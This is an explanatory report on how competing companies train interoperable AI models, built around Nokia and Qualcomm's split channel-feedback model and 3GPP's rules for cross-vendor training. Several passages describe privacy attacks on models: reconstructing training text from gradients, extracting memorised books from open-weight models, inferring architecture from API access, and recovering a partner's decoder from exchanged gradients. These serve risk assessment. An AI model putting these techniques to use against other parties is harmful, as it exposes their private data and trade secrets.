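# Collaborative training across competing AI providers: methods, standards and responsibility

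## What competing developers can share in training, and what they keep secret

In collaborative training across competing AI providers, companies that build their models separately get those models to work together, or let one learn from another, while each keeps its own designs secret. In mobile networks, for example, a phone measures the radio channel between itself and the base station and reports the result so that the base station can aim its signal. *Demonstrating Interoperable Channel State Feedback Compression with Machine Learning* (Korpi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test system in which the raw report was 71,680 bits every ten milliseconds. A neural network in the phone, the encoder, compressed it to 2,560 bits, and a second network in the base station, the decoder, had to reconstruct the report from those bits. The chip maker Qualcomm designed the encoder, and the network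 supplier Nokia designed the decoder.

When two companies each build half of a neural network, the simplest way to make the halves work together is to train them as one network, but that fully exposes both halves, and the companies have trade secrets to protect. Qualcomm and Nokia instead used sequential training, in which one company trains its half first and then sends the other a set of examples to train against. Nokia's *Demonstrating the value of interoperable multi-vendor AI in wireless networks* describes these examples as a dataset of input-output pairs, with no proprietary details of either implementation.

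### What a model consists of

A model is a function with adjustable numbers in it. A very small one is

prediction = a × x + b

The form of that line, one multiplication and one addition, is the architecture. The numbers a and b are the parameters, or weights. The training data are values of x paired with the right answers.

Suppose a model predicts ax + b, where a is 2 and b is 0, and the first training example has x = 3 with the right answer 9. The model predicts 6, which is 3 too low. If the error is the square of the miss, calculus gives its slope as −18 for a and −6 for b. This pair of slopes is the gradient. The minus signs mean that raising either parameter lowers the error, so training raises both slightly. A step of one hundredth of the gradient makes a 2.18 and b 0.06, and the prediction rises to 6.6. Training repeats this over many examples. Large language models are trained the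 same way, with billions of parameters.

A company can publish or withhold a model's data, architecture and parameters separately. Developers of commercial models seldom publish everything, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), because they want to keep a competitive edge. A vendor-specific model is one whose maker discloses neither the architecture nor the parameters.

### What can cross the boundary between companies

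Sharing raw training data is the least selective option, because the receiver gets all of it, including facts the sender may not have meant to pass on. Korpi and colleagues point out that the channel measurements in the phone case carry some information about the phone's surroundings. The two sides have to agree on the format of the records and the meaning of the labels, but they do not have to agree on anything about their models. In practice, most of the obstacles are not mathematical. Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor (2026), in *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data*, name privacy law, worries about ownership and the difficulty of integrating different systems.

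Input-output examples show what the sender's model produces for given inputs. Korpi and colleagues call such a dataset an "implicit description" of the encoder. With a few hundred thousand examples, a receiver can build a model that works with the sender's or imitates it, at least over the range of inputs the examples cover, without knowing how the original works inside. Both sides must agree on the format of inputs and outputs. In the phone case, they also need a common codebook for turning the encoder's output into bits. Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher's outputs, relies on the same kind of data.

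Gradients can reveal the private data used to compute them. In the small example above, anyone who sees the gradient can divide −18 by −6 to get 3, the private input. If they also know a and b, they can work out the right answer too. This simple division no longer works once the gradients of many examples are added together. But even in large networks, the gradient of a layer is built from combinations of the vectors that entered it, so it limits which words could have been in the text.

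In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) exploited that relation. They acted as a server that follows the rules but tries to read its participants' text, and tested the attack on current models, such as Google's Gemma 3, using passages from Wikipedia. On models that generate text, their reconstructions scored above 70% on a measure of word overlap with the original, even after participants added modest protective noise. An older attack recovered almost nothing under such noise.

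However, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, found that attacks that recover training data from gradients have inherent limits against practical training set-ups. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) gives one reason: participants usually train for many steps before they send anything, and it is much harder to recover data from the accumulated change than from a single gradient. Both works predate *TIGER*, which improved these attacks by coping with noise and larger batches. A company that sends single-step gradients from small batches should probably assume that the receiver can read the text. Sending the result of long local training is safer, but doesn't guarantee that the text stays private. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates, adds further protection. Whatever protection they use, sender and receiver need the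 same architecture and the same current parameters, because a gradient specifies how to change one particular model and is useless for any other.

A developer that shares all of a model's parameters and its architecture has shared the model itself. The receiver can run, alter and probe it without limit, and may be able to extract some of its training data. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorised most books. But they extracted nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B by supplying only the novel's opening words.

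A model's parameters can also reveal the mix of data used to train it. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the proportions of different kinds of text in a model's later training by using its parameters and those of its base model, the pretrained model it was built from. For two small models, BERT and GPT-2, the average errors per category were 0.046 and 0.104, compared with 0.154 for guessing equal proportions. The GPT-2 result is not much better than the guess, and the method assumes that the investigator can sample from the same sources as the developer, so the study shows a potential risk more than a practical method of industrial espionage. A recipient who only wants to run the model has to agree with the developer on little beyond the licence. Combining it with another model requires more agreement, as the discussion of federated averaging below shows.

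Finally, developers can share nothing in training and combine only the answers of their finished models. *Federated Inference* (Seo, Catak and colleagues, 2026) argues that this suits owners who treat their models as strategic assets and who avoid joint retraining because of cost, regulation or intellectual property. The owners agree on the form of the question and on how to combine the answers. In the strict version defined in the paper, cryptography hides even the individual answers from the other owners.

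Ordinary commercial access is looser, and it reveals a little about a model's architecture. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) used only response times and the probability a model gave to each word it produced. Across 32 open models, they estimated the width of the internal layers with an average error of 23%. For models above three billion parameters, their estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53%. Models with billions of parameters required more than 200 billion tokens (pieces of words) of queries, so a rival would pay heavily for a rough idea of size. Providers also risk customers storing the answers, which costs less and gives them input-output examples.

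### Federated averaging, and why it needs one architecture

The best-known method of joint training works with parameters. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed it at Google for mobile phones, under the name federated learning. A server sends the current parameters to the participants. Each trains the model for a while on its own data, which stay where they are, and sends the changed parameters back. The server averages them and starts the next round from the result. With three participants the rule for each parameter w is

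new w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

where n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of training examples that the participants hold.

Suppose three firms hold 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 examples and all start from a = 2 in the small model above. After local training, the first firm has a = 2.6, the second 2.2 and the third 1.9. Each firm's value is weighted by its share of the examples, so the new value is 0.1 × 2.6 + 0.3 × 2.2 + 0.6 × 1.9 = 2.06. A plain average would have been about 2.23. The weighting pulls the result towards the largest firm's data. The server calculates b the same way, and all three firms begin the next round with identical models.

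The sum makes sense only because a plays the same role in every firm's model. If the second firm had used a × x² + b × x + c, its a would play a different role, and its c would have no counterpart. Two language models of different design have this problem with billions of parameters. This is why *FedTopo* (2026) notes that conventional federated learning assumes an identical architecture.

Firms that want to average their models' parameters need a common starting point as well as a common design. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks of the same design to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples. Averaging their parameters produced a network that did better on the full training set than either original when both had started from the same random parameters, but a bad one when they had started from different parameters. A likely reason is that the units inside a network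 have no natural order, so two networks can perform the same functions with different units, and averaging them position by position then mixes unrelated functions.

Firms can combine their models' outputs even if the models work differently inside. Suppose the three firms' models receive the input x = 3 and return 8.4, 9.3 and 8.8. With weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the average is 0.84 + 2.79 + 5.28 = 8.91, and each firm can train its own model towards that answer. In one common version, described by Bourgerie and colleagues, the participants run their models on a shared set of unlabelled inputs and exchange the predictions. This requires inputs that every participant may see and an agreed meaning for the outputs. The predictions still reveal something about the participant that made them.

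In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 61 academic language models from researchers around the world and combined up to 32 of them. Methods that chose between models, or passed text from one to another, could use the originals. Methods that combined parameters needed a common architecture, so the team first distilled each of the 32 models into a copy with the Qwen-2.5-7B architecture, and those methods combined the copies.

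Companies can also standardise the size of the output from a layer in the middle of their models. *Communication-Efficient and Interoperable Distributed Learning* (Krouka and Bennis, 2025) simulated four vendors, each with a different network for classifying images of Japanese characters. The vendors agreed only that a certain layer must output 432 numbers per image. Each sent these numbers and the correct labels to a server, which passed the whole collection to every vendor, and each vendor trained the upper half of its own network on it. Afterwards, the lower half of one vendor's network worked with the upper half of another's about as well as with its own, and in some pairings better. The vendors kept their parameters and architectures private but shared their labels. The experiments measured accuracy and the amount of data sent, but not what a competitor could reconstruct from the 432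 numbers. The task was also much smaller than training a commercial language model.

### Owners of data and developers of models

Collaborative training covers two different kinds of cooperation. Hospitals that want a better diagnostic model may be unable to pool their patient records but willing to share a model, so federated averaging suits them well. Qualcomm and Nokia also have data to protect, but each company's main secret is its model, which must also work with the other company's product.

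Most writing on federated learning concerns the first group. In *Towards Open Federated Learning Platforms*, Duan (2023) reviewed the existing surveys and found that nearly all of them describe one arrangement, in which a server sets a training task and data holders carry it out. The data owner is then "more like a worker than a collaborator", in Duan's words, and trains mainly for the server's benefit. *Distributed Subliminal Learning* (2026) still describes collaborative learning as largely the exchange of parameters.

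Research on participants with different architectures has grown, but much of it is motivated by something other than secrecy, usually that some participants have weaker hardware or unusual data. A researcher who designs the whole system can see every model in it. *FedRE* (2025) mentions that a participant's architecture may be private, but its method keeps the classifier, the final part of the model, the same for everyone. *FedVP* (2026) comes closer to the needs of separate developers. Its participants keep their own language models unchanged and share small verifiers, trained locally to check answers. The tests covered five medical question-answering datasets and two model families, Llama and Qwen, both of which anyone can download.

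Testing also makes cooperation harder between model developers than between hospitals. Hospitals that train one model together can all test the finished model, but developers who keep their models secret can test only the combination, and either developer may later change its model.

Any such arrangement raises four questions:

1. What do the companies exchange, and what must they standardise first?
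2. What can the receiver, or an outsider, infer from it about the data or the model behind it?
3. Who gains, and is it the company that supplied the data or did the training?
4. Who answers for it when the joint result fails?

The fourth is awkward even for the phone and the base station, because a poor connection may come from the encoder, the decoder or the examples used to link them, and neither company can inspect the other's half to find the cause.

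## Nokia and Qualcomm: two halves of one model trained separately

In beamforming, a base station with several antennas sends the same signal from all of them with slightly different strength and timing, so that the waves reinforce one another at one phone and partly cancel elsewhere. The right settings depend on how walls, distance and passing cars affect the signal, and they change as the phone moves.

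If the phone and base station transmit on the same frequency, the base station can often work out the beam settings from the phone's transmissions. Many networks use a separate frequency for each direction, so the base station has to send a known test signal and wait for the phone's report. A more detailed report gives a better beam but uses radio capacity that could carry other data.

In the experiment by Korpi and colleagues, the phone calculated the best antenna settings and reported those instead of its raw measurements. The setting for each antenna is a complex number, a pair of ordinary numbers that give strength and timing. The base station could send the phone up to four data streams, called layers, at once, each with its own beam.

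### How far the encoder compresses the report

The system divides the radio band into narrow slices, or sub-bands, because the best settings vary a little with frequency. The encoder handles one layer and 14 sub-bands at a time. Before compression, such a block takes up

8 antennas × 14 sub-bands × 2 numbers × 16 bits = 3,584 bits

The encoder turns the block into 64 numbers. A quantizer then rounds them to values from a shared codebook, using two bits per number, so the block shrinks by a factor of 28 to 128 bits. The whole band has 70 sub-bands, so each layer needs five blocks and four layers need 20. A full report is therefore 20 × 3,584 = 71,680 bits before compression and 20 × 128 = 2,560 bits after it, which matches the sizes given earlier. The phone sends 100 reports a second, so compression cuts the traffic from about 7.2 million bits a second to 256,000.

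The settings can be compressed this much because they follow patterns. For example, neighbouring sub-bands usually have similar settings. A neural network can learn these patterns from examples, but the decoder's reconstruction is never perfect.

### Measuring the accuracy of the reconstruction

The usual measure is squared generalized cosine similarity, or SGCS:

SGCS = |vᴴv̂|² / (‖v‖² × ‖v̂‖²)

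Here v is the list of correct antenna settings and v̂ is the decoder's version. For real numbers, vᴴv̂ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For complex numbers, the sign of the imaginary part of each entry in v changes first. ‖v‖² is the sum of the squared sizes of v's entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a base station has two antennas and the correct settings are (1, 1). The decoder returns (1, 0.5). The top of the fraction is (1 × 1 + 1 × 0.5)² = 2.25, and the bottom is 2 × 1.25 = 2.5, so the score is 0.9. A phone with a single antenna would then receive 90% of the power that the ideal beam would deliver. A reconstruction of (1, −1) scores 0, because the two waves cancel at the phone. A reconstruction of (2, 2) scores 1, because only the antennas' settings relative to each other matter, and the base station sets the overall power separately.

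*Contrastive Predictive Coding with Compression for Enhanced Channel State Feedback* (Radwan, Syed Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) uses the name SGCS for a different formula. That formula depends on the size of the error and would give (2, 2) a score of 0.5, so the paper's results are not directly comparable with Nokia and Qualcomm's.

### Three types of training

3GPP, the mobile industry's standards body, has studied how two companies could train such a pair. Its *R2 input to TR 38.843* (2023), a late draft of the study's report, distinguishes three types of training.

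In Type 1, one company trains both halves together and gives the other the half it needs. The recipient gets a working model, including its parameters, so the model cannot stay proprietary, according to the draft. Radwan and colleagues found that most research on the problem uses Type 1 because it is simple. Much of the published evidence therefore comes from an arrangement that competitors would be reluctant to accept.

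In Type 2, the companies also train the halves together, but each half stays on its owner's computers. For each batch of samples, the phone side encodes the samples and sends the results to the network side. The network side decodes them, calculates the error, updates its decoder and sends back the gradient, which the phone side uses to update its encoder. According to 3GPP, both models can stay proprietary in Type 2, assuming that whatever the exchange discloses about their structure is not proprietary.

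In Type 3, each company trains its half separately, usually with a dataset passed between them. Sequential training is a form of Type 3. *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (2025) reports that 3GPP's later work on reference models and datasets concentrated on Type 3.

Type 3 also requires less coordination between companies. One decoder may have to serve phones from many makers, and *An Overview of the 3GPP Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that under Types 1 and 2 the network supplier would have to coordinate joint training with all of them. Under Type 3, adding a new phone model need involve only its maker and the network supplier.

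### How Nokia and Qualcomm trained their halves

Korpi and colleagues started with the encoder:

1. Qualcomm trained an encoder and a decoder together, with the quantizer between them. This decoder was only a proxy, which Qualcomm needed for training the encoder and did not send to Nokia.
2. Qualcomm ran hundreds of thousands of channel samples through the finished encoder and quantizer. It recorded each sample together with the 64 rounded numbers that came out.
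3. Qualcomm sent Nokia these pairs and the codebook for turning bits back into numbers.
4. Nokia trained its own decoder to turn the 64 numbers back into the original sample, with SGCS as the measure of error.

A network supplier could repeat this for every phone maker and keep a library of decoders, but storing them all and switching between them quickly would take a lot of resources. Nokia therefore also trained one common decoder on the combined datasets and gave it an extra input, an index that identifies the encoder. The decoder needs the index because different encoders may use different codes for the same channel. One encoder might represent a certain channel by 1 and its opposite by −1, while another does the reverse, so the number 1 is ambiguous without the index. In operation, the phone includes the index in its report. *An Adaptive CSI Feedback Model Based on BiLSTM for Massive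 MIMO-OFDM Systems* (2024) had already proposed a single decoder for encoders from several manufacturers.

The procedure also works in reverse. The network supplier trains a decoder with a proxy encoder and sends out a dataset, which the phone maker uses to train a matching encoder. The phone maker can later improve its encoder without asking the supplier to change the decoder. In February 2025, Nokia and Qualcomm reported that they had repeated their demonstration in this order, and that the two orders performed within a few percentage points of each other.

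### Accuracy and speed

Korpi and colleagues tested two Qualcomm encoders on channel data from their prototype hardware. One was a convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, and the other was a transformer, the design behind large language models. The scores are SGCS values:

| Encoder | Qualcomm's own decoder, trained jointly | Nokia's dedicated decoder | Nokia's common decoder |
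|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, average of four layers | 0.823 | 0.820 | 0.816 |
| Transformer, strongest layer | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.973 |
| Transformer, weakest layer | 0.683 | 0.665 | 0.668 |
| Convolutional, average of four layers | 0.815 | 0.814 | 0.806 |
| Convolutional, strongest layer | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.969 |
| Convolutional, weakest layer | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.638 |

On average, separate training reduced performance by less than half a percent with a dedicated decoder and by about one percent with the common decoder. The losses were larger in the weakest layer, where the signal reaches the phone by more complicated paths and is harder to compress. In that layer, the transformer encoder's performance fell by 2.6% with Nokia's dedicated decoder.

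The test of the common decoder was fairly easy because both encoders came from Qualcomm. Encoders from rival chip makers, trained on different measurements, could differ more. Qualcomm's proxy decoders and Nokia's decoders were also all transformers. Rohde & Schwarz's *ML-based CSI-RS feedback enhancements* offers some evidence from another pair of companies. It describes a decoder the company built for its network tester to work with a Qualcomm encoder, although the two companies had trained their models by different methods.

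Korpi and colleagues then measured download speeds at ten outdoor positions on Nokia's campus in Murray Hill, New Jersey. The phone was in a vehicle and the radio unit was in a fifth-floor window above a car park. Three positions had no direct line of sight. They compared neural compression with a conventional 5G report, in which the phone chooses from a fixed grid of beams. With an encoder and decoder trained on both indoor and outdoor data, speeds rose by 28% to 96%, and by 67.5% on average. Training on outdoor data alone gave an average gain of 61.8%, less than the 66.5% from indoor data alone, even though the test was outdoors. The team thinks this is probably because the outdoor training data was unusually free of noise.

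The authors acknowledge that the comparison may overstate the neural system's advantage, because the conventional report used one beam for the whole band while the neural system adjusted the beam for each sub-band. They do not think this was a major factor. However, 3GPP mostly used a more detailed conventional report as its benchmark, and the gain over that would probably be smaller. It is also hard to tell from the speeds how much performance separate training loses, because every pair tested over the air had been trained sequentially.

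### How much accuracy separate training costs

*Rethinking the Foundations of Two-Sided AI Models for 6G* (Chen et al., 2026) states that Type 3 "incurs substantial performance degradation" and cites 3GPP's study. Nokia and Qualcomm found almost no degradation. The 3GPP draft contains results that support both statements, because the loss depends heavily on how many models have to work together.

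Companies submitted simulation results to the study, comparing separate training with joint training of one encoder and one decoder. The losses in SGCS were:

| What has to fit together | Encoder trained first | Decoder trained first |
|---|---|---|
| One encoder and one decoder, same type of architecture | 0 to 2.9% | 0 to 1.5% |
| One encoder and one decoder, different types | 0.2 to 2.7% | 0 to 5.1% |
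| Several encoders and one decoder | 0 to 5.0%, but 11.6 to 73.7% in two companies' results | – |
| One encoder and several decoders | – | 0 to 6.6%, but 37.9 to 87% in five companies' results |

For a single pair, the loss ranges from nothing to about 5%, and most companies reported less than 2%. Nokia and Qualcomm's results fall well within this range. Losses of 40% or more appeared only when one model had to work with several others.

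Some companies avoided the very large losses, and the draft suggests this may be because they gave the shared model special handling, such as an extra adaptation layer for each partner. The index in Nokia's common decoder serves a similar purpose. Without such handling, one model has to work with several incompatible codes at once. Some of the smaller losses are not specific to separate training, since companies that trained one decoder jointly with several encoders, using Type 2, still reported losses of up to 6.5%. Calling the losses "substantial" is therefore fair for separate training with several partners and no special handling, but misleading for Type 3 as a whole.

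These figures come from simulations by companies with a stake in the standard, and they cover only the strongest one or two layers. The largest losses Nokia and Qualcomm found were in the weakest layer, so the simulations may understate the loss for a phone that receives four streams.

According to the draft, matching architectures help, most clearly when the decoder is trained first. The phone maker then has to reproduce the code of a proxy encoder it has never seen, and other patterns may be easier for a different type of network to learn. When the encoder is trained first, the network supplier only has to train a decoder to reverse a finished code. This may be why Nokia's transformer decoder worked well with Qualcomm's convolutional encoder, with a loss of only 0.001.

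The training order also affects whether companies should share numbers from before or after rounding. With the decoder first and different architectures, losses reached 5.1% with rounded numbers but only 2.0% with unrounded ones, which give the phone maker a more exact target. Only three companies tested unrounded numbers. With the encoder first, unrounded numbers gave no such advantage, and some losses were larger, probably because the decoder receives rounded numbers in operation and so should train on them too. Qualcomm sent Nokia rounded numbers.

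Either way, the rounding should be part of the training. 3GPP's *FL summary # 1 for inter-vendor training collaboration* (2025) notes that accuracy suffers if a company adds rounding only after training. The dataset also has to be large enough. When the second company trained on far fewer examples than the first, the additional loss was between 0.6% and 4.8%, but it was less than 0.6% when the subset was well chosen.

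Nokia researchers had also looked for ways to improve decoder-first training. Starting with the encoder gave better early results, but that order makes it harder for the network to use different models for different sites. *Network-first Separate Training with Raw Dataset Sharing* (2023) proposed a modified decoder-first method that performed about as well as encoder-first training and nearly as well as joint training.

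### What exchanged gradients give away

Oh and colleagues make a stronger case against Type 2 by showing that the company with the encoder can use the gradients it receives to find out how its partner's decoder works.

The key quantity is the Jacobian, a table of slopes that gives the change in each of the decoder's outputs when one of its inputs changes slightly. The gradient that the decoder's owner sends back is

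gradient = constant × Jᵀ × (reconstruction − correct answer)

where Jᵀ is the Jacobian with its rows and columns swapped. The encoder's owner knows the correct answer, because both companies train on the same samples. It doesn't know J or the reconstruction, but it can find both by sending the same message twice for two different samples.

Suppose a decoder has one input and one output, and the constant factor in the gradient is 1. For a certain message, the decoder's output is 5 and its slope is 3, and both are secret. If the correct answer for the first sample is 1, the gradient is 3 × (5 − 1) = 12. The encoder's owner then sends the same message for a sample whose correct answer is 2 and gets back 3 × (5 − 2) = 9. The correct answers differ by 1 and the gradients by 3, so the slope must be 3. Dividing 12 by 3 shows that the output was 4 above the first correct answer, so the output was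 5. The same principle applies to a real decoder, but it has many inputs and outputs, so the attacker needs many samples and has to solve a system of linear equations.

In simulations that compressed the channel data to a quarter of its size, the recovered Jacobian was almost exact, with a normalised squared error of −58 decibels, or about 1.5 parts in a million. The error in the recovered decoder outputs was larger, at about 3.5%. The attacker does not get the decoder's parameters, and each Jacobian describes the decoder only near one message. But the Jacobian shows how to change that message to push the decoder's output in a chosen direction, and an attacker who repeated the procedure for many messages could build a detailed picture of the decoder.

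Oh and colleagues call such a partner "honest-but-curious". That label seems generous, since the partner has to repeat messages deliberately, and the decoder's owner could check for this. A more careful attacker might vary the messages slightly, probably losing some accuracy.

### Training with one number instead of a gradient

Oh and colleagues propose an alternative in which the decoder's owner returns a single number. The encoder's owner makes a small random change to its parameters, encodes each sample with both the old and the changed parameters, and sends both results. The decoder's owner makes a random change to its own parameters, calculates the error before and after the two changes, and returns the difference. Both companies then move their parameters in the direction of their random changes if the error fell, and in the opposite direction if it rose.

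Suppose, for example, that two companies split the small model from the previous section, a × x + b. One holds a = 2 and the other holds b = 0, and they use the same training example as before (x = 3, right answer 9). The true gradient was −18 for a and −6 for b.

The companies first raise a by 0.01 and lower b by 0.01. The error falls by 0.1196, and dividing by 0.01 gives a slope of −11.96 for a and +11.96 for b. The estimate for b has the wrong sign because the companies can't tell from a single number whose change helped. Next they go back to the starting values and raise both parameters by 0.01. The error falls by 0.2384, which gives −23.84 for each. Averaging the two estimates gives −17.9 for a and −5.94 for b, very close to the true gradient. With many parameters, the companies need more random changes to get a reliable average.

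Oh and colleagues tested the method in a simulation by adapting a trained encoder and decoder to a new cell with a different shape. The method was about as accurate as exchanging gradients. The encoder's side needed 3.65 times less memory, because it no longer had to store intermediate results while waiting for a gradient, and the decoder's side sent over 15,000 times less data. But the encoder's side sends at least two encoded versions of each sample instead of one.

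The paper argues that the method prevents the leak because no gradients cross the boundary. That may be too strong, because the encoder's owner can estimate a gradient by averaging many error differences, which is how the method trains the encoder. A partner could probably use the same averaging to study the decoder, but it would need many more exchanges, and the random changes to the decoder would add noise.

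It is also unclear how often companies would need such fine-tuning. Nokia and Qualcomm tested a general model at an indoor site absent from its training data. At all four positions there, download speeds were within 1% of those achieved after the companies added data from the site. If that holds more widely, exchanging a good dataset once may be enough for most places.

### What the dataset reveals about the encoder

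In sequential training, the sender chooses the samples, so the receiver can't probe the sender's model in this way. But the receiver can still learn a lot from the dataset about what the encoder does. Nokia's decoders could reverse Qualcomm's encoders almost as well as Qualcomm's own decoders could. Nokia could presumably also have built an imitation encoder by training in the opposite direction, from the samples to the 64 numbers, though Korpi and colleagues did not test this.

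When the decoder is trained first, the phone maker can use the dataset to train an imitation of the network's decoder, then train its own encoder against that imitation. 3GPP considers this feasible, along with training the encoder directly on the dataset.

A dataset doesn't directly disclose the encoder's architecture, its parameters, or how much computation and power it needs. For a chip maker, these may well be the more valuable secrets, since the encoder has to run on a phone many times a second. Companies also seem to distinguish between sharing a dataset and sharing a model's structure. In the 3GPP discussions of October 2025, several supported sending the dataset with a description of how the encoder divides up its input, while Huawei, Ericsson and Panasonic opposed sharing the model's structure.

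The 3GPP draft assumes that antenna settings are not private data. Korpi and colleagues were more cautious about what the samples might reveal about a phone's surroundings. They used only measurements from their own test equipment, and they suggest synthetic data as another solution.

The proxy decoder can still be useful after training. In its draft, 3GPP considers letting the phone run one to check its own reports. If the proxy's reconstruction is poor, the encoder may be at fault, or the phone may be in a place unlike those in the training data. If the reconstruction is good but the connection is still bad, the problem is more likely to be in the network's decoder or the radio link. The check is only as reliable as the match between the proxy and the real decoder, which the phone maker cannot inspect.

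## The 3GPP mobile standard: rules for training across vendors

Nokia and Qualcomm could agree between themselves on the format of their dataset, but five network suppliers and 20 phone makers would need 100 such agreements. Mobile companies usually avoid this problem by writing common rules at 3GPP, the Third Generation Partnership Project, which has specified every generation of mobile network since 3G. It is a partnership of seven regional standards organisations, and most of the people who write its specifications work for competing companies.

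### How 3GPP makes decisions

Company engineers do the technical work in working groups. RAN1 designs the signals and reports that phones and base stations exchange, and RAN4 sets performance requirements and tests. A plenary above them approves projects and settles disputes. It meets every March, June, September and December, according to the timeline in *Combined Slides 3GPP Webinar R20 2026* (2026) from ATIS, the American partner organisation.

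3GPP tries to decide by consensus. Its *Draft Agenda* (2026) for a RAN1 meeting asks companies to maintain objections only as "a very last resort". It also reminds them that competition law applies to the meetings and that they must declare any patents the standard is likely to need. A company can still challenge a working group's conclusion. In February 2026, one working group declared an agreement on how much spectrum 6G devices could use around 7 GHz, but some participants challenged it and the question went to the plenary, according to the wireless research firm Ofinno (2026).

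### From study to standard

3GPP publishes its specifications in packages called releases. It usually studies a technology first and writes binding specifications only if the study goes well. In Release 18 it studied three uses of AI in the radio link: compressing the phone's channel report, choosing beams and locating phones. According to *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN*, Release 19 then set rules for beam selection, positioning and the prediction of channel conditions. Each of these can work with a model on only one side of the link. Compression needs matching models on both sides, and 3GPP kept studying it throughout Release 19.

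In June 2025, 3GPP approved a Release 20 work item (a project to write specifications) that includes compression. The schedule runs through 2027. Once 3GPP freezes a release, it makes only essential corrections.

The work item listed three ways for companies to train matching halves:

- Direction C, a fully specified reference model.
- Option 3a-1, a standard encoder structure with parameters that companies exchange.
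- Option 4-1, a standard dataset format with datasets that companies exchange.

All three depended on a review at the December 2025 plenary. RAN4 reported beforehand that it could complete the reference model and that the same encoder could provide the structure for option 3a-1. Five contributions stated a preference, according to 3GPP's *Moderator's summary for AI 9.3.1.3* (2025). Huawei wanted option 4-1, and the Japanese operator NTT DOCOMO wanted 3a-1. OPPO supported both but preferred 4-1, and ZTE supported 3a-1 and Direction C. A group led by the Chinese supplier CATT wanted all three.

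The plenary kept all three routes. 3GPP's *(DRAFT) Reply LS on specification of dataset and model parameters exchange* (2025), a draft letter to the groups responsible for the wider network, records the agreement to remove the conditions and start writing specifications. Companies are to exchange the data or parameters between servers, without using the radio link. The letter adds that 6G will not necessarily include all three routes. That warning seems realistic, because 3GPP has separately told its groups to avoid several options for the same function in 6G. Keeping all three was probably the easiest way to reach consensus, but it means more work for everyone who must implement and test them.

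By May 2026 the details were still unfinished. RAN1 was working on the dataset exchange and RAN4 was choosing the size of the reference model.

### Direction C: a published reference model

Under Direction C, the companies at 3GPP train first, together:

1. They generate channel samples by simulation and pool them.
2. They train a reference encoder and decoder and publish both, including the parameters.
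3. A phone maker trains its own encoder against the published decoder, whose parameters stay fixed.
4. A network supplier trains its own decoder against the published encoder in the same way.

The phone maker and the supplier never have to exchange anything, because the reference model fixes the code that the two halves use. A phone encoder that used a different code would score badly with the reference decoder during training, so every phone encoder learns roughly the same code, and every network decoder learns to reverse it. The companies disclose the simulated samples and the reference model they built together, but keep their own products secret.

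The companies share the work of building the reference. 3GPP's *Ad-hoc minutes for NR_AIML_air_Ph2* (2026), from a RAN4 meeting in May 2026, sets out how much each would contribute. For each combination of environment, antenna layout and radio settings, every company is to provide 25,000 samples from simulations of whole networks, plus 10,000 at each of two noise levels from simulations of single links. If the group uses every combination under discussion for the smaller antenna sizes, that comes to about 1.3 million samples per company. Simulated data reveals nothing about real phones and places, but it makes the reference depend on how realistic the simulations are. The Chinese phone maker vivo wanted three quarters of the samples to come from whole-network simulations, to keep performance high in the field.

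The companies disagreed about how large the two halves should be. RAN4 aims to limit the encoder to 500,000 parameters and eight million arithmetic operations per run, because it has to run on a phone. Apple proposed making the decoder's internal layers twice as wide as the encoder's, which raised the average accuracy score by 1.8% in its tests without adding work for the phone. Samsung, Ericsson and the test-equipment maker Anritsu preferred to keep the two halves equally complex. Ericsson and Anritsu would have to run the larger decoder, while Apple, which makes phones, would not. Participants at the meeting chose four transformer blocks of the same width for each half as a baseline, and agreed to check whether a larger decoder would improve performance substantially.

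Companies also disagreed about how to produce reports of different lengths. A base station may request from 64 to 768 bits in total, and one encoder has to produce all of these sizes. The simplest method cuts the encoder's output short when the base station requests fewer bits. The alternative gives the encoder a separate final layer for each size. Companies found little difference for short reports, but separate layers improved accuracy by 3% to 10% for long ones. Qualcomm wanted separate layers, while Huawei preferred cutting the output, partly because companies using option 3a-1 will exchange parameters for the same structure, and separate layers would add to that work.

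### Option 3a-1: a standard encoder with exchanged parameters

Here the network supplier first trains a decoder together with an encoder that has the standard structure. It sends the encoder's parameters to the phone maker but keeps the decoder secret. The phone maker runs the received encoder on its own channel samples and trains an encoder of its own design to produce the same output.

The measure of success is the normalised mean squared error, or NMSE. For each sample, it divides the squared difference between the two encoders' outputs by the squared size of the supplier's output, which is treated as correct. Suppose the supplier's encoder produces (0.6, 0.8) and the phone maker's produces (0.6, 0.7). The squared difference is 0.01 and the squared size is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the error is 1%. The NMSE doesn't directly measure how good the beam will be, because some errors in the encoder's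 output affect the decoder more than others.

The supplier sends no channel samples in this version, and the transfer is small. An encoder with 500,000 32-bit parameters takes up two megabytes. However, the phone maker can run the encoder on as many samples as it likes and use the results to train an imitation of the supplier's decoder. Option 3a-1 therefore protects the supplier's data better than its code. Since the structure is already public, the parameters don't reveal the architecture the supplier uses in its products.

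The supplier pays to train an encoder it will never sell. The phone maker has to match a different set of parameters for each supplier, and possibly for each new version of a supplier's decoder.

### Option 4-1: a standard format for exchanged datasets

Option 4-1 also starts with the supplier, but the supplier sends examples instead of parameters. Each example pairs antenna settings with the encoder's output for those settings. Nokia and Qualcomm's later test, which trained the decoder first, is closer to this option than their first experiment, which ran in the opposite direction, from phone to network.

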